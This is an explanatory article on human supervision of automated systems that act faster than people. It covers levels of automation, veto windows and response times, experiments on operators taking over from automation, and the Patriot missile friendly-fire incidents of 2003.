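# Human supervision of machines that act faster than people: in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

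## The three kinds of supervision and the time each one needs

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and intervenes when necessary, while the machine does the moment-to-moment control. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, and control room operators supervise power stations this way. Three phrases describe the person's position relative to the control loop, an engineering term for the cycle in which a system measures something, acts on it and measures again. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act until that person approves. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop or override it. A person is out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

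A single car can involve all three kinds of supervision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the vocabulary of human involvement in AI, describes a vehicle that changes lane only after the driver confirms, chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and out of the loop for emergency braking, which happens too quickly for anyone to correct. The phrases therefore describe a person's relation to one function of a machine, and two people can disagree about whether "the system" has a human in the loop just because they have different functions in mind.

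Much of the early work on supervisory control concerned teleoperators, remotely controlled machines for places that are dangerous or hard to reach. In the late 1970s T. L. Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was developing such a system for a mechanical arm. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded the position and entered a short program that made the arm grip the nut, turn it 180 degrees and pull. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread, and the arm went back to turn it again. The arm ran the program alone, but the operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick, or freeze the arm with a stop button, which kept the operator on the loop. The force limit was a rule set in advance, meaning a limit, trigger or permission that people fix before the machine runs and that the machine applies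 without further approval.

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a US National Research Council workshop report, distinguish a strict sense of "supervisory control" from a broader one. In the strict sense, a computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and actuators, and a person adjusts it now and then. In the broader sense, the computer processes data for display and turns the person's commands into detailed actions, without immediate feedback to that person. Speed matters most in the strict case because the computer can sense and act repeatedly without waiting for anyone.

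In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired that workshop, divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Planning and programming come before the machine runs, and much of the learning comes after. Monitoring, diagnosing and intervening happen while it runs, so a fast machine leaves less time for them.

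### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan also objected to the common view that automation is all or nothing. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, repeat the objection and add Sheridan's observation that systems which leave the operator nothing to do are rare. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a scale of ten intermediate positions in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Most later writers use a reworded version from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases both versions and adds the matching mode of supervision.

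| Level | Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | Parasuraman and colleagues, 2000 | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, then hands it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help at all | 1978: in the loop; 2000: manual work |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | The computer works out options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
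| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take | The computer suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The same | In the loop |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person "a restricted time to veto", then acts | On the loop |
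| 7 | The computer does the job and must tell the person afterwards | The same | On the loop if the person can still undo the action, otherwise out |
| 8 | The computer does the job and tells the person only if asked | The same | Out of the loop |
| 9 | The computer does the job and tells the person if it decides to | The same | Out of the loop |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

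One of the smaller differences is that in 1978 a computer carried out the person's decisions even at the lowest level, whereas the later version starts from manual work. The change at level 6 matters more. The 1978 version required that the person have enough time to object, but the later one requires only some time, so a system that gave its operator forty milliseconds would satisfy it. The later wording appeared before 2000, since Hawley and colleagues print it in a list adapted from Sheridan's 1992 book on supervisory control.

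An experiment with a search-and-rescue robot supplies a concrete level 6. *Plan or not* (2014) describes a person directing a remote robot while seeing only the robot's own video. Each time the robot finished an action it beeped and gave the person ten seconds to choose the next one. One version of the robot, which could plan, then carried out the step that it had already highlighted on the screen. The other version went on waiting. After ten seconds of silence the first robot moved and the second did not, so the first operator was on the loop and the second was in it, though both had the same screen and the same beep. (The robots also differed in their ability to plan, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the timer.)

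### Four things to automate

A single level of automation doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over, so Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper's main criterion for choosing these degrees is their effect on human performance. Reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions are secondary criteria.

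Two car safety features show the difference. A collision warning gathers radar data and works out that a crash is near, then leaves the driver to decide whether to brake and to press the pedal. Automatic emergency braking automates those first two functions to the same degree, but it also performs the last two, deciding to brake and applying the brakes, so the driver finds that the car has acted.

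A machine that collects and interprets information can shorten the time a person needs to grasp a situation, while one that decides and acts usually shortens the time available for objecting. A designer can therefore automate heavily and still leave the person able to influence the outcome, provided that most of the automation is in the first two of the four functions, collecting and interpreting information. But a supervisor who sees the world only through the machine's analysis has little to check that analysis against. Baum and Laux call this arrangement hybrid, meaning that the person's judgement depends on the machine's representation of the case, and contrast it with a complementary arrangement in which the person forms a judgement separately.

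### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux argue that the most important boundary in the ten levels lies between level 5 and level 6, where the person's causal role changes in kind. The scale makes this step look like one more increase in the machine's authority. At level 5 the person's role is constitutive, because the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. At level 6 it is corrective, meaning that the process produces its output by default and the person can prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

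The practical test is whether the process continues when the person does nothing. A process that needs the person's approval stops, while one that the person can only interrupt keeps running. A silent supervisor may have checked and agreed, or may have fallen asleep, and the machine does the same thing in either case. Baum and Laux do not regard watching silently as idle, because an attentive supervisor would have caught a bad output. But that assurance depends entirely on the supervisor being able to intervene in time.

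Researchers disagree about where being in the loop ends and being on the loop begins. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model the person as an "oracle" that a computer program consults, a device from the theory of computation, and classify arrangements by how much the person's answer can change the result. If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, they call this "trivial monitoring" and group it with being on the loop, because the driver can halt the process but cannot steer it. In Baum and Laux's scheme the same driver is in the loop, because no route takes effect without the driver's approval. Classifying by how much of the decision belongs to the person is reasonable, but where speed is the problem, what happens when the person doesn't respond matters more, so the definitions at the start of this section are based on that.

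An approval gate guarantees that a person did something, but not that the person exercised oversight. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant and concluded in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that routine approval provides no oversight at all. A fast machine that needs hundreds of approvals an hour encourages routine approval.

Baum and Laux also divide corrective supervision by when it happens. Synchronous supervision takes place in real time and can change the current action. Asynchronous supervision, such as a weekly review of logs, can change only later actions. In anticipatory supervision, a person sets limits beforehand and can revise them with experience, as when a driver adjusts how early the emergency brake triggers. Baum and Laux count all three as being on the loop. Under the stricter definitions used here, only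 synchronous supervision qualifies, because a person who reviews last week's log or sets a threshold cannot stop an action under way. The broader use of the label can mislead, because a company could describe its staff as "on the loop" when nobody there could have stopped any particular action.

### Objections to a single scale

Many specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, think that levels of autonomy have done harm. A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that they had been unproductive as a basis for planning development, and recommended that the Pentagon abandon them. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and colleagues made a similar case in 2013 in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, arguing that autonomy is not one quantity that a machine has more or less of. A robot may handle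 one task unaided and fail at the next, and its independence changes with the situation.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed the constructive side of this criticism in *Coactive Design* (2014). Dividing tasks between person and machine leaves out how each depends on the other while both are working. A person who has handed over a task still needs to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it, and a level number doesn't show whether they can. This seems to be the most relevant criticism for fast systems. Two machines at level 6 can be very different to supervise if one displays its next move clearly and the other leaves it hard to find in a log.

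Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects another assumption, that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. Yet he rates airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons high on automation and low on human control, because they leave no time for a person to intervene. The trade-off he rejects in general therefore still applies to the fastest machines, for which he recommends careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

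In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces. They also question whether levels of automation are useful at all for highly automated systems.

Defenders of the levels reply partly by claiming less for them. Canellas and Haga (2020) report Sheridan explaining that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation", and Shneiderman quotes an earlier remark of Sheridan's that people had taken them more seriously than expected. Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the 2000 paper, defends more in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argues that researchers can simplify stages and levels into a single "degree of automation", or elaborate them where necessary, and so meet some of the doubts about their use in design.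 The defence works for description, because a list that separates approving an action from vetoing it, and vetoing it from hearing about it later, is useful even if it predicts little. But neither version of the list includes time, so a supervisor with ten minutes to object and one with a tenth of a second are both at level 6.

### The veto window and the response time

Two quantities fill that gap. The veto window is the time between the moment a person could first see an action coming and the moment it can no longer be stopped or undone. The response time is the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the time the intervention takes to work. With *W* for the window and *R* for the response time:

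*R* = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + taking effect

A veto can work only if *R* < *W*.

Suppose the operator of the robot with the ten-second timer needs one second to register the beep, five to work out from the video where the robot is, two to decide and one to click. That takes nine seconds, so the operator can veto the move in time. If the operator also looks after a second robot, whose beep came six seconds earlier, three seconds of work on that robot remain when the first one beeps. The operator then needs twelve seconds, and the first robot moves before the veto, although its level of automation is still 6.

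How quickly a person responds depends on the task and on whether they are expecting it. A volunteer who is waiting for a light and only has to press a button needs about 0.2 seconds, according to *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), by David Woods and colleagues. Drivers have more to do, and *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), Marc Green's review of braking studies, estimates 0.7 seconds for a driver who expects to brake and about 1.5 for one surprised by an obstacle. Airliners carry a computer that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assume that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds of the first instruction, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011).

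Responding to an alarm in a control room takes far longer, because the operator may first have to find out what is wrong. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, counts an operator who has ten minutes to act as little or no protection. It assumes that an operator who has forty minutes will fail roughly one time in ten. Those figures and the pilots' five seconds are planning assumptions, not measurements of what people do.

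Machines can act much faster than people. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, 2022) found that the most common race between trading firms on the London Stock Exchange lasted five to ten millionths of a second. On power grids, automatic relays detect a short circuit and open switches to isolate it. The European Union's 2016 rules for connecting generators provide for clearing such faults within 0.14 to 0.25 seconds. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (David Moore and colleagues, 2003).

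| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Most common trading race in London | 0.000005 to 0.00001 seconds |
| Clearing a fault on a European grid | 0.14 to 0.25 seconds |
| Person presses a button at an expected light | about 0.2 seconds |
| Driver brakes when expecting to | about 0.7 seconds |
| Driver brakes for a surprise obstacle | about 1.5 seconds |
| Pilot starts to follow a first collision instruction (assumed) | 5 seconds |
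| Slammer infections double | 8.5 seconds |
| Plant operator deals with an alarm (planning allowance) | 10 to 40 minutes |

Pressing a button takes a person more than 20,000 times as long as the shortest trading races last. No training or better display can make a person fast enough to supervise single trades at that pace, so anyone assigned to do so is out of the loop, whatever their job description. These trades happen at machine speed, a pace at which actions take effect before a person could notice, understand and respond. Grid protection also works at machine speed. A prepared person might just be able to move a finger as fast as a relay acts, but they would also have to recognise the fault and choose the right switch, and the switch needs time to open.

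Slammer is less clear-cut. An administrator who recognised the worm in its first minute could still have disconnected a network it had not yet reached. The window closed almost at once for the first infected computer but stayed open for some minutes for the rest of the organisation. The length of a window therefore depends on whether the person hopes to stop the first action or a later one.

Having enough time is necessary but not sufficient, because the person must also judge correctly and have the authority to act. The time needed and the time available both vary from one occasion to the next, so comparing their averages can mislead. A person who has been idly monitoring a reliable machine may need much longer than an alert one. The time available can also be shorter than it looks, because it starts when the person could first see the action coming, which may be well after the machine selected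 it. Chiodo and colleagues list delayed notification and insufficient reaction time as separate ways for human involvement to fail, but they have the same effect here, since a warning that arrives four seconds late reduces the time to spare by as much as a supervisor who is four seconds slower.

A person in the loop also has a time limit. The machine waits for approval, but the action may stop being useful in the meantime. Approval to intercept a missile is useless once the missile has landed. If the person takes too long to respond, the machine misses its chance to act. When people are out of the loop, nobody has to respond quickly while the machine runs. They need the time beforehand, to choose and test its limits and to decide how it should treat cases they have not yet seen.

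## Experiments on people who take over from automation

A supervisor's response time depends partly on what the supervisor was doing beforehand. People who have spent an hour watching a machine do a job are often slower to take it over, and make more mistakes, than people who were doing the job themselves. Specialists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The term describes the person's state rather than the system's design, so the problem can affect someone who is on the loop, with a working stop button and plenty of time to press it.

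Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe four ways people get worse at a task once they no longer control it directly. They miss changes, trust the machine too much, lose track of what the system is doing and forget how to run it by hand. Endsley's earlier work with Esin Kiris points to two further causes. People take in information passively when they don't have to act on it, and they lose the feedback their own actions used to give them.

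### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already described most of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants that run continuously, and argued that automating them can add to the problems with human operators. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

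Taking over requires manual skills that fade without use. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. After a long period of monitoring, an expert may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation.

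Operators also need time to understand what a process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has had no such preparation.

Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively to a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. In 1987 the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit without setting the flaps and slats, which give a wing extra lift at low speed. The warning system that should have alerted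 them did not work, and all but one of the people on board died.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, although engineers often praise equipment that degrades gracefully. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot counteracted the uneven thrust until it no longer could. The aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

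One of Bainbridge's ironies applies especially to fast machines. A designer installs a computer because it decides more quickly than a person and takes more factors into account. The person supervising it therefore cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. If the designer chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the person's sense of what is acceptable is a poor test of the computer's decisions.

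*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies, and later evidence supports some parts of it better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked sixteen airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, so judgement may fade before manual control does. A review of case studies, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

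### What happens when the automation stops

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested the problem with a car navigation task. They compared five ways of dividing the choice of route between a person and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend decisions. At one extreme people chose without help, and at the other the system did everything. In between, the system offered advice, acted once the person agreed (in the loop), or acted unless the person objected (on the loop).

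Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had been choosing manually, and those who had worked with intermediate levels of automation were slowed less. Endsley and Kiris also questioned participants about the situation, to measure perception, comprehension and anticipation separately. Under automation, participants perceived the facts on the screen as well as before but understood less well what those facts meant for the task.

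Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely reason for the loss of awareness. If they are right, telling supervisors to pay more attention will do little, because participants in the experiment saw the information but did not understand it.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports a second experiment, with thirty students, which Kaber and Endsley had also described two years earlier. It compared ten ways of dividing four functions between person and computer: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen, and the students had to eliminate them before they arrived, though too many appeared to eliminate them all. In two of the four ten-minute trials the automation failed three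 times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen and asked questions.

Students did best in normal running when they did the planning and the computer carried out the actions. But those who had lined up boxes in advance for the computer recovered control more slowly after a failure and eliminated fewer boxes by hand. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the students concentrating on future targets instead of the present. The finding is awkward for supervisory control because supervisors are supposed to plan ahead.

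Students' situation awareness was better when the computer made or shared the choice between options, the opposite of the 1995 result. The box task overloaded people, so automation probably freed some of their attention, whereas people choosing routes had less to gain from help. Automation can therefore improve awareness in a busy operator and reduce it in an idle one, and good awareness does not guarantee a quick takeover.

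### Does more automation make failure worse?

By 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey had combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it operated at a higher level or reached further along the sequence from gathering information to carrying out an action. Their hypothesis was that more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse. This is now known as the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

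The studies measured different things, so the meta-analysts turned each result into a ranking and calculated a rank correlation. A value of +1 means the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation | Results of individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 12 positive, 3 none, 1 negative |
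| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 5 negative, 3 none, 1 positive |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 negative, 4 none, 2 positive |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 6 negative, 4 none, 2 positive |

The benefit of automation in routine work is well supported. The evidence that people do worse when it fails is weaker, because the results for manual performance and situation awareness reached the usual 5 per cent threshold only in tests that looked for an effect in one direction. A rank correlation also shows the direction of an effect but not its size, so readers cannot work out from the table how many seconds a supervisor loses.

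Onnasch and colleagues found that manual performance after a failure dropped most when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation with manual performance after a failure fell to −0.90. The researchers suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of a situation in a way that reading an analysis does not.

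Despite the apparently decisive figure of −0.90, there is only thin evidence that failures are especially damaging beyond the boundary. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure. Both used students as participants, and Manzey and Onnasch worked on both experiments. The boundary is still plausible, and it agrees with the results of the route-choice experiment.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning also objected that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Another of the four, with working air traffic controllers, found no effect of automation on any of the six measures in the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the lumberjack model may predict what happens in simple laboratory tasks that students learn in a few hours, but they doubt that it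 applies to complex work, where the whole system behaves in ways that studying its parts does not reveal.

Their doubts came from a long series of simulator experiments. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists studies going back to 1997, on subjects ranging from trust in automation to automated procedures, most of them done in the simulator at Halden in Norway. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of the lumberjack model with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full control-room simulator. The crews followed procedures with help from a computer, at four degrees of automation from fully manual upwards. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the model predicts. Neither workload nor performance when the automation failed showed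 the expected effects.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections. The most important is that the computer guiding the crew through the procedures kept working when a valve in the simulated plant's pressure relief system failed to close. Reliable guidance might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack model is about what happens when the guidance disappears or is wrong.

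Wickens and colleagues also object to how the experiment measured awareness. The crews had to judge which plant measurements mattered, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues criticise the experiment for not measuring routine performance and for using only eight crews for each order of conditions, which may be too few to detect a real difference. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation.

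In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion. The two sides seem to have tested different things. The nuclear experiment is good evidence that trained crews can still understand and control a plant when a computer handles the procedures. It provides little evidence about how crews cope when the computer is wrong, which is the case a person supervising a fast machine has to deal with. Other work with professionals is also inconclusive. In an American air traffic simulation, more automation lowered the controllers' situation awareness, but where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated it better with more automation.

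### Hands on the wheel and understanding the road

Driving researchers have the best measurements of how many seconds a takeover takes. Partly automated cars steer and keep their distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises, and some more advanced cars let drivers look away until the car signals them to take over. In an experiment, the simulated car typically sounds a warning, and the takeover time runs from that warning until the driver first brakes or steers.

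Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from about 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the warning made a sound or a vibration instead of only appearing on a screen. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or other device, or doing a side task that kept their eyes off the road.

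Real drivers probably do worse than these averages. Volunteers in a simulator know that something is going to happen, and a repeated emergency is easier to handle than a first one.

A short takeover time shows only that the driver has touched the controls. Understanding the surrounding traffic takes longer, and Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017) measured this in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* They showed 34 people animated videos of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting from one to twenty seconds, and asked them to reconstruct the final scene by placing cars on a map. Participants placed the cars more accurately after longer videos, with the improvement levelling off at between seven and twelve seconds. Their judgements of the other cars' speeds were still improving at twenty seconds. They watched the screen from the start and had no side task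 to interrupt.

Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) reported in *Transition to manual* that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control to stabilise their steering. In *Take over!*, Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions.

| What the driver has done | Typical time after the warning or first look |
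|---|---|
| First touched the brake or moved the wheel | about 3 seconds |
| Grasped where the other cars are | 7 to 12 seconds |
| Judged how fast they are moving | 20 seconds or more |
| Steadied the steering | 35 to 40 seconds |

Suppose a car warns its driver eight seconds before it would reach a stopped lorry. By the usual measure, a driver who brakes after three seconds has taken over in time, and that is enough if braking is the right response. A driver who has to swerve must know whether the next lane is clear, and may start turning several seconds before knowing this. The veto window is the same in both cases, but swerving requires more understanding of the situation.

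Recent work does not suggest that experience with real products has removed the problem. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings on cars that still require constant supervision. Some studies find an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also find that drivers look away from the road much more often once the system is on.

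### Remedies that researchers have tried

The most popular remedy is intermediate automation, which leaves people part of the task. Endsley and Kiris found that it helped, but the experiment with the boxes showed that an intermediate level does not help in itself. The students who recovered badly still chose the boxes but no longer carried out their choices one at a time. Onnasch and colleagues also found no level below which extra automation was harmless. Their narrower advice was to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if manual recovery matters.

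Keeping people involved can make overall performance worse. Bainbridge mentioned an experiment in which this happened with a computer aid, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. Designers have no formula for the best compromise between automation and human involvement, and EE World quotes Sheridan as expecting the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

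Returning the task to people from time to time has better experimental support. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) had volunteers fly a simulator while an automated system watched the engines. The volunteers were supposed to catch the system's failures but missed most of them during the first forty minutes. Some then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards they detected significantly more failures than volunteers who had not. The experiment covered only three half-hour sessions, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or how often a working operator would need to take over the task.

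Bainbridge had similarly proposed that operators maintain their skill through a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Where that is impossible, they need a simulator, which has to be realistic if they are to learn quick and accurate reactions. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. The most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators get almost no practice on the job.

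Better displays have a more mixed record. Dutch researchers compared three interfaces for supervising a partly automated car. The one that used lights and a vibrating seat to draw attention to the road improved hazard detection and awareness, but only in some scenarios. Onnasch and colleagues found no effect of display design across their 18 experiments, but thought they had too few studies to rule one out. Bainbridge suspected that a display that makes everything obvious may help people react but leave them with less knowledge to rely on when it fails, because people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means.

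### When the takeover must happen within seconds

Most of this evidence comes from tasks in which people have at least several seconds to respond, and some from tasks lasting many minutes, so not all of it applies to faster events. At machine speed, the out-of-the-loop problem makes no practical difference, because even a perfectly alert expert would respond too late. Endsley and Kiris's participants took longer to decide after their expert system failed, but that delay matters only if an unimpaired person would have responded in time.

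The findings matter most when the window for intervening is only slightly longer than an alert person's response time. If a practised operator needs six seconds and the window lasts eight, a three-second delay from poor awareness makes intervention impossible. With a ten-minute window, the same delay is unimportant, although misunderstanding the situation could still ruin the response.

Within a few seconds, people can carry out a response they already know, such as braking at an alarm, but they rarely have time to work out a new one. Bainbridge thought that highly practised manual responses could "buy time" in failures that were not too fast, provided that operators had rehearsed every category of failure. She also thought that if a response required more actions than anyone could perform in the time, a machine should do some of them automatically. A person responding in this way is mostly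 carrying out a rule set in advance.

A warning that people can hear or feel helps them notice a problem sooner, even in a three-second takeover. Spells of manual control make a supervisor more likely to notice a problem at all. Displays that support understanding help only if the person has time to look at them, which took seven seconds or more for a simple road scene in the driving experiments. No experiment described here tested whether any of these measures lets people catch an error that a machine makes and completes within one second.

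Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, can deal with failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. In her view, if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

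## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

Incoming missiles often leave people too little time to decide how to respond, so the US Army's Patriot air defence system has a mode in which it fires by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people on board. Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the crews' supervision of the system and how much the equipment that should have identified the aircraft.

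### From detection to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit side by side at radar screens. The battery normally reports to a battalion command post that coordinates several batteries. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how the system engages a target.

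The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it by comparing its speed, height, angle of descent and other characteristics with stored criteria. The battery also sends the object a coded radio signal, called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. The crew combines these results with other information, such as reports from other units, to judge whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow the crew to fire. An operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

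In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until an operator authorises it, so the crew is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the crew on the loop. Hawley's main criticism is that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, because operators have few ways to influence how the system chooses targets while it is running.

The automatic and semi-automatic modes use the same classifications, so a crew that accepts every classification in semi-automatic mode will fire at the same targets as the automatic mode would, only a little later.

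### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft.

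Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado's descent met the criteria for this classification, which were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the IFF signal and got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. A second, unencrypted form of IFF, which all coalition aircraft used, might have identified the Tornado, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only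 through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, puts the whole interval from classification to impact at three minutes. A minute was enough time to fire, but the crew saw nothing on their screens that would make them doubt the symbol. Evidence that might have raised doubt existed elsewhere, since the other Tornado's IFF was working and the aircraft was following the published height and speed procedures for its return. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had had more information.

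The crew could also have held fire. According to the board, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may lose its radar and be killed, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew followed the rules of engagement. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

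It is unclear whether the battery was in automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, which suggests they were in the loop, while Hawley's account of the following days implies that the automatic mode was already in use. The crew's formal role may have made little difference, because their only information was the machine's classification.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. The order in effect added an approval step to an on-the-loop system, but crews gave approval with the same control that readied a launcher.

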